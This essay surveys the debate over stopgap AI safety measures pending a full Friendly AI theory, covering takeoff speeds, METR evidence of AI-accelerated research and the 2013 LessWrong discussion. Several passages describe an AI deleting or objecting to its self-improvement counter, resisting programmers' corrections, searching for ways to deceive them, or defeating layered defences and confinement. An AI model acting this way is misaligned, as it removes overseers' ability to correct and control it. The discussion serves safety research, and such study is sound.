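# Whether to build stopgap safety measures while a full theory of Friendly AI is unfinished

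## Friendly AI, stopgaps and slow takeoff

Friendly AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) whose goals are good for humanity and stay so as the system improves itself. Yudkowsky developed the idea at the Singularity Institute, an American non-profit which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The institute wanted a complete theory of how to build such a system before anyone built an AI that people could no longer control. Nobody has completed that theory. In January 2013 Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala asked whether the institute should also back imperfect safety measures in the meantime. The question is still open, and AI systems are now far more capable than they were then.

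Whether to build stopgap measures depends largely on how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to something far beyond it. People have time to find out where an imperfect measure fails and fix it if the transition is slow, but not if it is fast.

### What a full theory would contain

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) applied the term "Friendly AI" to AI systems that can make real-world plans in pursuit of goals and that benefit people without harming them. The definition is demanding because it covers every system with at least that planning ability, however capable. A method that works only because the AI is not yet very intelligent, or because it believes something false, does not qualify. Yudkowsky expected such methods to work for a while and then "fail utterly in the long term".

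Yudkowsky wanted AI researchers to be cautious in the way a bridge engineer is. The engineer assumes that far too many vehicles will cross, most of them heavy lorries, whereas a cautious forecaster of toll revenue assumes that few will. Yudkowsky therefore assumed that the AI rewrites itself quickly and could hide its reasoning, and that its programmers have made basic philosophical mistakes. On those assumptions, any error in the first system to pass human level must be one that people can undo.

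He split the work into content (which decisions are right), acquisition (building an AI that can learn the content) and structure (building an AI whose goals lead it to keep learning the content). He thought structure was the part unique to Friendly AI. Programmers will almost certainly make mistakes, and an AI that treats its present goals as a possibly faulty approximation has a reason to accept the programmers' corrections, while one that takes those goals as final has a reason to resist them.

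Three years later, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a goal for such a system in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky called what Fred would choose with better information his "volition". He wanted the AI to work out what humanity as a whole would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to their own ideals, and had matured together. The AI would act where those wishes agree. Where they are too chaotic to predict, it would call a programmer or shut down. Yudkowsky meant this as a starting procedure that could be replaced if humanity's extrapolated wishes favored something else. In the essay itself, he called it obsolete and said he might drop the idea within a year, so it is better read as a sketch of a specification than as a finished specification.

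A full theory would have at least these parts:

- *A specification of values.* The difficulty is that a goal can sound right and still be satisfied by a disaster. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that learns to make people smile and ends by covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. *So You Want to Save the World*, a list of open problems that was in circulation by 2012, concedes that nobody had a plausible algorithm for extrapolating human values.
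- *A decision theory*, meaning a rule that turns beliefs and goals into choices. The rule has to remain sound when the choice before the AI is whether to rewrite the rule. The same list of open problems adds a related difficulty: if an AI replaces its picture of what the world consists of, a goal that it had stated in the old terms may no longer refer to anything.
- *Stability under self-modification.* The AI's goals have to survive its changes to its own code and its construction of a successor. In 2004 Yudkowsky thought this "relatively straightforward" in theory, an opinion that MIRI's later formal work put to the test. He thought it much harder to find a goal that could safely be held fixed.

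A project has to succeed at all of them. Preserving an AI's goals perfectly through every revision doesn't make it safer if the goals are wrong. A theory that is three-quarters finished may therefore give very little protection, which is the practical case for having stopgap measures in place while the work continues.

### What a stopgap does not promise

A stopgap is a safety measure meant to lower the risk until a full theory of Friendly AI exists. Its designers do not claim that it will work at every level of capability, and they may not claim that it will keep working after the AI modifies itself or that it settles what the AI should value.

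*Creating Friendly AI* itself proposes a stopgap, called a "controlled ascent". Yudkowsky worried that an AI might begin to improve itself explosively before its builders had finished their safety work, and the controlled ascent was meant to let them catch up. The simplest version counts the improvements that no programmer has reviewed. Suppose a self-improving program normally makes 1,000 improvements to itself in a day. When 50,000 unreviewed improvements have accumulated, the program stops improving itself and alerts the staff. If the count still reaches 51,000, it saves its state and shuts down.

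Yudkowsky listed the counter's weaknesses. It misses a takeoff that consists of a few very large improvements. An AI that edits its own code might delete the counter, thinking it is a bug. A more mature AI could notice that something had switched off its self-improvement and object. After that point, a safeguard works only if the AI's own goals justify it, which already requires some of the theory. Although Yudkowsky had ruled out relying on limited intelligence as a solution and called the counter "only a makeshift safeguard", he recommended it as a temporary measure for every program that recursively improves itself, because it was an ordinary programming job and required no research breakthrough.

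He also asked less of companies than of his own institute. The institute was to build in as much Friendliness as the AI could represent, well before it was needed. A company that took the prospect of superhuman AI seriously could keep the structure just one step ahead of need and implement the tenth of the content that provides nine-tenths of the benefit.

Developers can build a stopgap before a takeoff or during one. A stopgap built beforehand is ready when the takeoff begins, but its developers have to guess what the dangerous system will look like. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, call this the nearsightedness of present safety work, because specific measures may not help against the AI that eventually arrives. During a takeoff, developers can study the systems themselves, but they have to finish each measure before the capability it guards against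 appears.

### Slow and fast takeoff

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by duration in *Superintelligence* (2014). AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, reproduces his categories, but other writers set different boundaries between them.

| | Slow | Moderate | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | months or years | no such category | weeks or hours |
| Bostrom, 2014 | decades or centuries | months or years | minutes to days |
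| Cotton-Barratt and Ord | years or decades | no such category | months, weeks or days |

An eight-month takeoff is slow, moderate or fast depending on the author. For stopgaps, the useful measure is how long people have to respond. A takeoff is slow if they have years or more, and fast if they have days or less.

Definitions based on duration are also hard to apply because people disagree about when a takeoff starts. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test that avoids this problem. As AI Impacts quotes it, a takeoff is slow if there is a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because a weaker version of a technology is easier to build and usually comes first, and he thought weaker AI would already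 transform the economy.

"Slow" in this sense can still be very quick. The post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* considers a case in which AI substitutes perfectly for human labour and AI output triples every year. World output first doubles within one year when AI output goes from equalling human output to three times as much, raising the total from two units to four. Four years before that year began, AI output was only about one-eightieth of human output, so total output almost doubled over those four years too, and ordinary growth in human output completes the doubling. This counts as a slow takeoff, although AI goes from about 1 per cent of the economy to three-quarters of it in five years. Another weakness is that the test would give no warning if output grew at ordinary rates right up to a sudden catastrophe, as Yudkowsky expected.

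Bostrom's account of what sets the speed is a simple ratio, which *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading guide to the book, gives as follows:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort put into improving an AI system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. While humans supply the effort, it grows at the pace of budgets and hiring. Once the AI supplies much of it, each improvement increases the effort available for the next. If that effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Growth is faster still if recalcitrance falls, but a rise can cancel the effect of the added effort.

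By definition, any stopgap will fail at some level of capability. In a slow takeoff, people can see it failing and replace it while the AI is not yet overwhelmingly powerful. In a fast takeoff, the AI may go from a level where the measure works to one where it no longer matters before anyone has looked. According to a 2020 reader's summary of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom concludes that humanity's fate then depends on preparations already in place. Those preparations have to work the first time, without adjustment, at every level the AI passes through, which the full theory promises and a stopgap does not. In a fast takeoff, a stopgap can at best prevent the takeoff from starting, or interrupt it early, as Yudkowsky's counter would.

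Cotton-Barratt and Ord give further reasons to prefer a slow takeoff. Researchers who know what kind of AI they face could do work several times as valuable, and the total amount of work might grow a hundredfold or more once the danger looks imminent. They favour pushing towards a slow takeoff, but they think today's technical research should mostly prepare for a fast one, because so little other work would get done in that case. By their reasoning, the likelihood of a slow takeoff is not enough to justify working today on measures that would pay off only if takeoff is slow.

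Opinion has long been divided on whether a fast or slow takeoff is more likely. In 2001, Yudkowsky thought an extremely rapid takeoff was both the most probable outcome and the prudent assumption. Tomasik, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, thought a slow takeoff was more likely because almost all past progress in AI had come in small steps, computing power limits what one clever idea can achieve, and an AI that wanted to overtake the world would have to out-produce the whole world economy. Even so, he expected that humans would eventually be unable to keep pace with AI thinking and would have to hand control to something faster. A slow takeoff gives a series of stopgaps more time to work, but a lasting solution is still needed.

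### How far the present resembles a slow takeoff

World output has not yet doubled within four years, let alone within one, so Christiano's test cannot yet distinguish a slow takeoff from a fast one. Researchers have to look instead at AI systems and the companies that build them.

The best-known measurement comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its "time horizon" is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled human needs for the task. In METR's table of January 2026, the time horizon was 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the original plot showed the horizon doubling every four months.

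The steady doubling time of AI time horizons is partly a product of the scale, so it does not mean that ability has progressed steadily. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in step with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. It found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

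The tasks are a larger worry, because a computer can check the answers to most of them. METR has begun to correct for this. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) presents METR's evaluations of public models on skills that matter for AI research, and its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that the new tasks are longer and more open-ended, and that the results on judgement were poor. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

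Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, a fast but steady pace. Any bias in the benchmarks carries over to the index, and in November 2026 Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this bias is severe. He compared the forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google had released on their own use of AI. Real research work was messier, and AI could finish only far shorter tasks than the charts implied. Between June and October, the length of task that AI could finish with an 80 per cent success rate in OpenAI's internal data grew much more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts.

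The critical question for stopgaps is whether AI has begun to speed up its own development, because that is how a slow takeoff would become a fast one. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, claimed in September 2026 that it had. Cunningham and colleagues found in the same month that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes the most detailed evidence since then, METR's investigation inside Anthropic. METR's staff had access to internal data and interviews from 12 August to 29 October. They estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). They were confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and very tentatively attributed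 about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI. Anthropic's researchers still used the models mainly as assistants. METR gave almost no weight to informal polls in which some employees guessed that the latest model let them work up to twelve times faster.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material and, by METR's account, removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. METR also warned that its index could overstate the real gain because it covers easily verified tasks, and that the earlier period might have been unusually slow. But METR said further automation of research could raise the true figure.

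In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads the report as a sign that full recursive self-improvement (RSI) may be less than a year away on a naive extrapolation. He points out that the public record alone looks like steady progress, and that the acceleration shows only when unreleased models are included. This would explain how Epoch's index and METR's finding can both be right. His extrapolation is less secure, because the estimates do not form a clean series. Anthropic's own estimates had been at least 1.5 times for one model and 1.7 for a later one, and METR's was higher than the second because it counted models that Anthropic had not yet released.

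A doubled pace also does not show that AI progress has become self-sustaining. In Bostrom's ratio, it shows that AI has added to optimisation power. Growth keeps accelerating only if each gain adds enough new effort to more than offset the rising difficulty of the next, and a single estimate of the current pace cannot show whether that will happen. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the following twelve months, but said it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its view of the possible obstacles several times during the work.

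The present still looks more like a slow takeoff than a fast one, because METR took eleven weeks to study the acceleration at Anthropic, and the company's progress had not outpaced human researchers by the time the study ended. But if the estimate is right, Anthropic now makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in two, so anyone relying on a stopgap there has half as long to find out where it fails.

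## The 2013 dispute over the Singularity Institute's plan

In *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, Fox and Sotala described what they took to be the strategy of the Singularity Institute (SI), where Sotala was doing research. The institute would first develop a perfect theory of Friendly AI. It would then use the theory to build a safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that performs at or above human level across a wide range of tasks, before anyone else built any AGI. Fox and Sotala thought the plan needed a fallback. They published their essay on LessWrong, a discussion forum Yudkowsky had started, and he and many others replied in the comments.

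The essay ends with three conclusions:

1. Developers who ignore Friendliness will probably build an AGI before anyone can build a provably Friendly one, so some effort should go into preparing for that.
2. If a fast takeoff were certain to follow soon after the first AGI, the theory could be worth pursuing even with a very small chance of success. Nobody knows whether that is certain.
3. People will make compromises and mistakes when they turn the theory into software. Even an AI built from the theory therefore needs the protections that a heuristic AI needs.

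At the time, "heuristic AI" meant an AI built from methods that work in practice, without a theory of why they work.

### The race to build an AGI

The institute led the field of Friendliness research with very few researchers because almost no one else worked on it. Fox and Sotala saw no reason why this lead should put it ahead in building an AGI. They had in mind competitors such as OpenCog, an open-source project that combined many techniques in one large and messy system. Because a project like this can use any technique that works, they expected it to finish sooner than one that accepts only what it can prove safe.

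People at the institute had told Fox the opposite. They argued that nobody can add safety to a finished AI, so research on Friendliness has to settle basic questions of design, and the answers would save any AGI builder a great deal of effort. Fox and Sotala doubted this. They compared the hoped-for theory with AIXI, a mathematical description of a perfectly intelligent agent, which researchers had scaled down only to toy programs. They thought a practical AGI would have to differ just as much from the institute's theory, and its builders would still need their own heuristics.

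Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, agreed in the comments that its design would probably not be ahead of the others. Later events support Fox and Sotala on this point, since companies have built far more capable AI without a full theory of Friendly AI. However, they did so by training large neural networks, and OpenCog played little part.

### Comparing the odds

Fox and Sotala illustrated their case with two invented strategies. One has a 10 per cent chance of achieving complete safety. The other has a 40 per cent chance of producing a measure that is only 40 per cent safe. If "40 per cent safe" means that the measure prevents a catastrophe with probability 0.4, the overall chances of safety are:

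Theory: 0.10 × 1.00 = 0.10

Stopgap: 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16

The stopgap comes out ahead, but Fox and Sotala wanted the institute to keep pursuing the theory while people developed the stopgap in parallel. If the two efforts are independent, both fail with probability 0.90 × 0.84 = 0.756, so at least one succeeds with probability 0.244.

That figure holds only if pursuing one project doesn't reduce the other's chance of success, which is hard to believe of an institute with so few researchers. If dividing the staff halves each project's chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.95 × 0.92), or about 0.126. This is better than working on the theory alone but worse than working on the stopgap alone.

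The figure also assumes that the projects would fail for unrelated reasons. If the same people design both, one misunderstanding about how AI works could ruin both. In the worst case, the theory succeeds only where the stopgap would have worked anyway, and the chance that at least one succeeds is no higher than 0.16.

The comparison also leaves out timing. A theory finished after someone has released a dangerous AI protects nobody, and Fox and Sotala's first conclusion is that the dangerous AI will probably come first. The theory's 10 per cent is comparable with the stopgap's 16 per cent only if it is the chance of finishing the theory in time.

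The comparison depends on the stopgap having a reasonable chance of working, and Fox and Sotala knew Yudkowsky would dispute this. They accepted that their preference might be wrong if heuristic approaches had a 99 per cent chance of leading to an immediate unfriendly takeoff. But they argued that people are overconfident, and that a "99 per cent" based on intuition really means about 70 per cent. This correction would raise the chance of avoiding an immediate disaster from 1 in 100 to 30 in 100. They offered it as a rule of thumb and did not measure anyone's forecasts.

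### Risks that compound

Yudkowsky complained of "strawmanning" and said he had never sought perfect safety for its own sake. He argued that measures people give a 40 per cent chance of working usually have no chance, because an AI that rewrites itself runs the same risk again and again.

Suppose that each change an AI makes to itself has a small probability *p* of corrupting its goals, and that these risks are independent. The probability that the goals are still intact after *n* changes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a risk of one in a million per change, the goals have about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a million changes, and less than a one in 10⁴³⁰ chance of surviving a billion. The developers would need to reduce the risk to about one in ten billion per change for the goals to have a 90 per cent chance of surviving a billion changes.

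Yudkowsky wanted to avoid running a fresh risk with every change. He thought exact methods might make this possible, because a computer chip is a highly deterministic environment. He claimed that an AI without such methods was doomed, but not that they would make an AI completely safe.

One commenter objected that the risks of successive changes cannot be independent, because an AI that modifies itself badly has a flaw in how it chooses modifications, and that flaw is either present from the start or absent. If 40 per cent of designs have no such flaw and all the others eventually fail, the chance of survival falls to 0.4 and stays there, however many changes follow. The commenter added that even an imperfect design might last if the risk shrank quickly enough from one change to the next.

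| Assumption | Goals intact after a million changes | Goals intact after a billion changes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent risk of one in a million per change | 0.37 | practically 0 |
| Independent risk of one in ten billion per change | 0.9999 | 0.90 |
| Risk of 1 per cent at the first change, halving at each later one | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 40 per cent of designs sound, the rest fail early | 0.40 | 0.40 |

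The objection refutes the claim that compounding makes failure inevitable for every heuristic AI. But it doesn't show that 40 per cent of designs are sound, and Yudkowsky in effect holds that almost none are unless their builders have dealt with this problem.

Testing can't easily settle who is right either. The commenter pointed out that ten successful changes are evidence of a sound design, but only when flaws show up often. If 40 per cent of designs are sound, as before, and the flaw in the others corrupts one change in ten, then ten clean changes raise the probability that a design is sound to about 66 per cent. If the flaw corrupts one change in a million, ten clean changes leave the probability at almost exactly 40 per cent, yet the flaw is still fatal over a billion changes.

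Another commenter thought that later versions of an AI might find and fix mistakes in earlier ones, including bugs its designers had missed. People who replied identified two difficulties. First, the bug may be in the part of the program that decides what counts as a bug, in which case the AI has no reason to correct it. Second, an AI that repairs itself may become better at pursuing goals without adopting the goals its designers had in mind. It could learn what they intended without that knowledge changing what it tries to do.

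A third suggestion was to forbid self-modification altogether, which would remove the compounding. Critics answered that an AI could write a new program and run it as a simulation, with much the same result. One critic argued that human-like learning requires an AI to write code that it later uses to think, so developers would have to check every fragment of that code against every other. Even if the restriction worked, systems without it might overtake the restricted AI.

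The calculation is less damaging to a stopgap than to a permanent solution, because a stopgap has to last only until something better replaces it. In Yudkowsky's earlier example, an AI makes 1,000 improvements a day. At that rate, with a one-in-a-million risk per change, it would have a 0.69 probability of keeping its goals intact for a year, and it would need more than 2,700 years to make a billion changes. In a fast takeoff, it might make a billion changes in days. So Yudkowsky's argument is very strong if takeoff is fast but much weaker if it is slow, and Fox and Sotala had already conceded the fast case in their second conclusion.

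### What a low standard does to researchers

Yudkowsky also argued that people find the flaw in their first design only if they hold themselves to a higher standard than a 40 per cent chance of success. Someone content with those odds would not work through the problem in enough detail to discover that the real chance is close to zero.

He advised anyone who wanted to add safety to an existing AI to pick one subproblem and find a solution they could know was correct. He suspected that people who did this would soon give up, because add-on safety would begin to look harder than building the AI itself. He compared add-on safety to making Google Maps play chess with its route-finding algorithm.

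His evidence was his own experience of hearing such proposals, and he did not examine any of them in his reply. The advice on method is sound, but it applies to good stopgaps as well as to the theory. Yudkowsky's counter of unreviewed improvements solved a small, well-defined problem, and he had listed exactly where it would fail. Following the advice means distrusting the figure of 40 per cent, but that is no reason to trust the theory's 10 per cent, which is just as much a guess.

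### If the proof is wrong

Fox and Sotala's third conclusion drew the least opposition. Yudkowsky had written a good deal about logical uncertainty, the idea that one should assign probabilities even to mathematical statements. Fox and Sotala pointed out that this must also apply to a proof that an AI is Friendly.

A commenter who had worked as a research assistant in cryptography agreed with Yudkowsky about how hard the problem is, but gave an example that supports Fox and Sotala. A major peer-reviewed journal had published a security theorem, and a student who tried to implement it for his thesis found a counterexample. Even a small chance of such an error can account for most of the risk. If a design has a one in a billion risk of disaster when its safety proof is correct, an even chance of disaster when the proof is wrong, and a one in 1,000 chance that the proof is wrong, the overall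 risk is about one in 2,000. Another commenter said it would be foolish to run even a correct design on ordinary computers, where a single altered bit in memory might change the AI's goal.

One proposed backup plan was to have several levels of security, so that a single error would not bring down the whole system. An example is "boxing", or confining an AI so that it can affect the world only through channels its keepers control. Yudkowsky called it stupid to have a human match wits with a hostile, more intelligent AI through a text channel. He was more open to tripwires, which halt the AI when they detect a warning sign, such as the start of a search for ways to deceive its programmers.

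Yudkowsky saw two limits to tripwires. An AI that rewrites itself will keep a tripwire, like any other safeguard, only if its own goals justify keeping it, and nobody knew how to write such goals. He also expected careless developers to misuse tripwires. When a tripwire showed that their approach was unsafe, they would patch the fault, declare the AI back on track and carry on, instead of abandoning the approach while there was still time.

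The discussion then got stuck on whether several weak layers of defence would together give much protection. Someone argued that an AI is less likely to beat two defences than one, unless they always fail together. Someone else replied that a superhuman AI would find a single weakness that defeats them all, a problem later writers call correlated failure. Another reader pointed out that both could be right, because extra layers may make a badly designed AI safer without making it safe enough to build.

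Muehlhauser, the institute's director, accepted that safety would need several layers, social as well as technical, and that a proof could never give complete certainty. A year later, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, applied the same reasoning to confinement. They rejected it as an alternative to Friendliness because it would set human intelligence against superhuman intelligence. It also might only delay the danger, because if one team has built and confined a powerful AI, other, less careful teams are probably close behind. But they thought confinement could be useful as an extra precaution while people were developing a safe AI, and they listed safe confinement methods among the research questions worth pursuing.

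### Whether a slow takeoff removes the need for the theory

Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, thought that Fox and Sotala had made too much of takeoff speed. He argued that even if takeoff were very slow, and the first AGIs were slow thinkers that nobody properly understood, people couldn't debug such a system without knowing what they wanted it to do, or ask it to solve a problem they couldn't state. These AIs would eventually have control anyway. Nesov added that AIs could grow powerful enough to threaten humanity gradually, without a sudden explosion, a possibility that later writers have examined at length. The theory would therefore be just as necessary in a slow takeoff, though a little less urgent.

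Fox agreed, and said the institute's research was the most important kind whatever the speed of takeoff. He then asked again whether people should also work on stopgaps. Nesov's argument shows that stopgaps can't replace the theory, but Fox had not said they could, and the argument does not answer his question.

The earlier figures can be adjusted for both points. Suppose a successful stopgap only provides more time to work on the theory, with an even chance of completing it in that time. The stopgap then leads to lasting safety with probability 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.08, which is less than the theory's 0.10. If nobody works on the theory, the stopgap's contribution falls to zero, as Nesov would expect. But if people pursue both, the total probability is 0.10 + (0.90 × 0.08), or about 0.17. On these numbers, the theory deserves priority, and the stopgap still adds substantially to the chance of success,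 provided it doesn't take too many people away from the theory.

Fox thought that early AGIs, if they were dull and near-human, could serve as test cases and perhaps as research partners. Nesov thought they would contribute nothing to the theory and probably little to its implementation. Sotala expected a fast takeoff eventually, but thought a long slow phase might come first. He favoured developing the theory while also working with the builders of heuristic AIs to make their systems safer. This would also teach the institute's staff skills they would later need to build their own AI.

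### Who should build the stopgaps

Fox and Sotala themselves made the best argument against the proposal, which was about the division of labour. The people building heuristic AIs might be better placed to develop safety measures for them, whereas no other organisation was working on a formal theory. The institute should therefore perhaps concentrate on that theory, and otherwise limit itself to persuading other researchers to take safety seriously and offering them theoretical insights.

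One commenter said that much of the protection was ordinary computer security, and that academics and companies were already making progress on more exotic tools, such as homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to work on data without decrypting it. The commenter expected the institute to struggle to recruit cryptographers good enough to improve on that work, and thought it should spend little on stopgaps unless it began to build an AGI. In that case, it should spend as heavily as anyone else who understood the danger.

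Fox replied that the institute could at least publish articles explaining how to apply known security techniques to AGI. This would be far easier than Friendliness theory, and nobody else was doing it. His reply exposes the weak point of the argument from comparative advantage. AI builders may be the right people to make stopgaps, but the world is safer only if they make them, and a developer in a race has reasons not to.

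Several people doubted that AI builders would use the results. One commenter wrote that any developers who don't care about human survival won't install anyone's safety plug-ins. *Simple freindliness*, a forum post subtitled "plan B for AI", addresses a milder form of this problem. It assumes that most AI projects will not adopt a complicated system of Friendliness, so it proposes rules that are simple and clear enough to spread widely. The first principle is that everyone who builds AI should understand that it can be a global risk. Yudkowsky's objection still applies fully to simple rules, because a rule that everyone can follow may fail to restrain the AI.

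Muehlhauser said that the institute already tried to influence leading AGI researchers and would continue to. He didn't expect much from this at the time, because he thought the people who would build the first AGI, 10 to 40 years later, were probably not those then in the field. He also thought that the institute needed better arguments and more visible progress on Friendliness before it could persuade even 10 per cent of the most intelligent AI researchers.

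Sharing safety research also conflicted with keeping dangerous knowledge private. One commenter suggested why the institute might need secrecy. To build a provably Friendly AI, researchers may first have to learn how to build an AI that pursues any goal they give it, and then spend much longer working out the right goal. Publishing the first result would help people who don't care about finding the right goal. Muehlhauser said the institute decided such questions case by case. A stopgap that reveals little about how to build an AGI avoids most of this difficulty, an advantage the participants did not discuss.

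### Imperfect AIs as stopgaps

The most ambitious stopgaps were themselves AIs. In 2010 the LessWrong post *What if AI doesn’t quite go FOOM?* ("FOOM" was forum slang for a fast takeoff) considered an AI that improves itself for a while and then reaches a hard limit. The post used invented figures to show why this would still be dangerous. If a supercomputer performs 10²⁰ operations a second, and working out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition takes 10³⁶, an AI that stops at 10²⁵ is far too weak to discover what humanity wants but might still be strong enough to take over cars, satellites and factories.

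The post treats coherent extrapolated volition as a "first-order" stopgap, because it would give people a good place to live while they worked out their final goals. To protect the world until coherent extrapolated volition was ready, it proposes a "second-order stopgap", a "shield AI" whose sole task would be to find and destroy any AI that was becoming too powerful. Its designers would make it aim to keep the world roughly as it is, and would set a fixed limit on its control of each of several thousand kinds of resource. The shield AI would not be provably Friendly, but the post suggests that it might be less risky than leaving AI development to careless experimenters.

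The post itself points out that people would want to switch the shield off once they had a Friendly AI, but a shield already close to the maximum possible power might be impossible to overcome. A more basic problem is that "roughly as it is" is a specification of values. The shield has to keep to that specification while growing strong enough to defeat every rival, so building it requires a large part of the theory that the stopgap was meant to do without.

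In the 2013 discussion, Wei Dai suggested that a heuristic AI that couldn't modify itself safely might instead design a cleaner and safer successor. The institute's researchers were trying to design such an AI themselves, and a heuristic AI might do it better if it was more intelligent than they were. Humans prove that heuristic general intelligence is possible, but nobody had shown that a cleanly designed AGI could exist. Humans also do some competent philosophy, so perhaps a heuristic AI could too.

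The difficulty was deciding what goal to give such an AI. Wei Dai suggested altruism towards some group of people, meaning that the AI would satisfy their preferences. One reply was that the AI could then reprogram everyone to have preferences that are easy to satisfy. It could instead serve people's preferences as they stood on a fixed date, but this would rule out moral progress. If it served their idealised preferences, it would have to understand something like coherent extrapolated volition. A defender of the idea thought this might be possible, but saw no way to be confident that the AI had understood correctly.

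Another commenter preferred a less ambitious AI that would take an instruction, work out a plan, check that the user approved, carry out the plan and go back to waiting. Such a system might be somewhat more intelligent than its user without causing a disaster, as long as it did not suddenly improve. This version abandons extrapolated volition and leaves the choice of goals with people, so a mistake in specifying human values does less harm. Its safety depends on limited capability, which Yudkowsky had accepted only as a temporary measure.

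### Biasing the odds

The people behind OpenCog had their own answer to the institute. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, thought that nobody could guarantee a Friendly AI. A proof would probably require major advances in several branches of mathematics. It would also need a formal definition of Friendliness, although moral philosophers had long failed to formalise human morality. And if the proof depended on the AI's surroundings, it would need a formal description of the physical world, for which there is still no complete theory. They aimed instead to make an AGI "significantly more likely than not" to be Friendly, and proposed nine ways of doing so:

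1. Give the AGI the ability to acquire ethical knowledge.
2. Teach it ethics through rich interaction suited to its stage of development.
3. Develop stable, hierarchical goal systems.
4. Keep the early stages of self-improvement fairly slow, with people closely involved.
5. Link the AGI tightly to the "Global Brain", the collective intelligence of people and their networks.
6. Encourage people with divergent views to build a consensus.
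7. Create a community of AGIs that support one another.
8. Advance AGI software and the theory of AGI ethics together, at a measured pace.
9. Develop advanced AGI sooner, not later.

The fourth proposal has the same purpose as Yudkowsky's controlled ascent, and the third addresses issues that his theory would also have to address. Goertzel and Pitt disagreed with the institute in the last two proposals. They wanted theory and working systems to develop together, rather than theory first as the institute wanted, and they wanted this to happen soon, before so much powerful technology was available that people with little interest in ethics could rush ahead by brute force.

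Goertzel and Pitt did not think governments would hold those people back. Before a breakthrough that convinced the public, officials could not separate AGI research from the useful AI already in search engines and trading systems. After one, the benefits would be so obvious that some countries would reject a ban, and violations would be harder to detect than nuclear tests. They thought a failed ban could be worse than none, because the work would move to countries with less concern for safety.

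They were writing about their own project, and developers have an interest in concluding that development should go faster. They also gave no estimate of how much any of the nine measures would improve the odds. If Yudkowsky was right that risk compounds, a gentle initial bias would be worth little after very many changes. However, the two sides were closer than they seemed on whether safety could be guaranteed, since Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser both denied that complete safety was possible. The two sides disagreed about whether people could reach acceptable odds without first understanding why an AI's goals would stay the same.

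Sotala was meanwhile helping to survey the range of proposals, and he quoted a draft of the survey in the 2013 comments. The finished version, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), sorted the proposals into measures society could take, external constraints on an AGI's behaviour, and designs that would make an AGI safe from within. It also identified which proposals looked most promising in the medium term and which in the long term.

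For the medium term, Sotala and Yampolskiy favoured regulation, merging humans with machines, confinement, AIs that only answer questions, and AIs with motivational weaknesses built in to make them easier to control. For the long term, they favoured AIs that learn human values and AIs with human-like architectures. In his 2013 comment, Sotala had explained that "human-like architectures" included approaches such as OpenCog. He was therefore willing to consider a heuristic design as a possible lasting solution, which went further than his essay with Fox.

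## MIRI's attempt at the full theory

The longer the full theory takes, the more people need stopgap measures. MIRI made the theory its main project in 2013. Over the next decade its researchers proved several theorems about idealised agents but made little progress on what an AI should value, and in 2024 the institute gave priority to other work.

### Why MIRI put mathematics first

In April 2013, MIRI (2013) announced that it would do less public outreach and concentrate on mathematical research. It divided the open questions of Friendly AI into mathematics problems, which people could already state precisely, and philosophy problems, such as how to extrapolate human values, which were still too confusing to state. MIRI hoped that researchers would eventually turn all the philosophy problems into mathematics, as Claude Shannon had done with the concept of information.

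MIRI started with the mathematics mostly for practical reasons. Good philosophical and strategic work was hard to buy, and groups at Oxford and Cambridge were already taking on the outreach. A mathematician could also work on a precisely stated problem without sharing MIRI's views about AI. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers commented on one draft result within hours of MIRI posting it. These were good reasons to expect quick progress on the mathematics, but they don't show that mathematics was the largest part of the theory.

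Yudkowsky gave a more basic reason in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, the transcript of a discussion with a grant-maker that later funded MIRI. He repeated the institute's earlier argument against trying to add safety to a finished AI. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt disagreed because he thought that the more technical work people did on safety, the later they could add it to a project.

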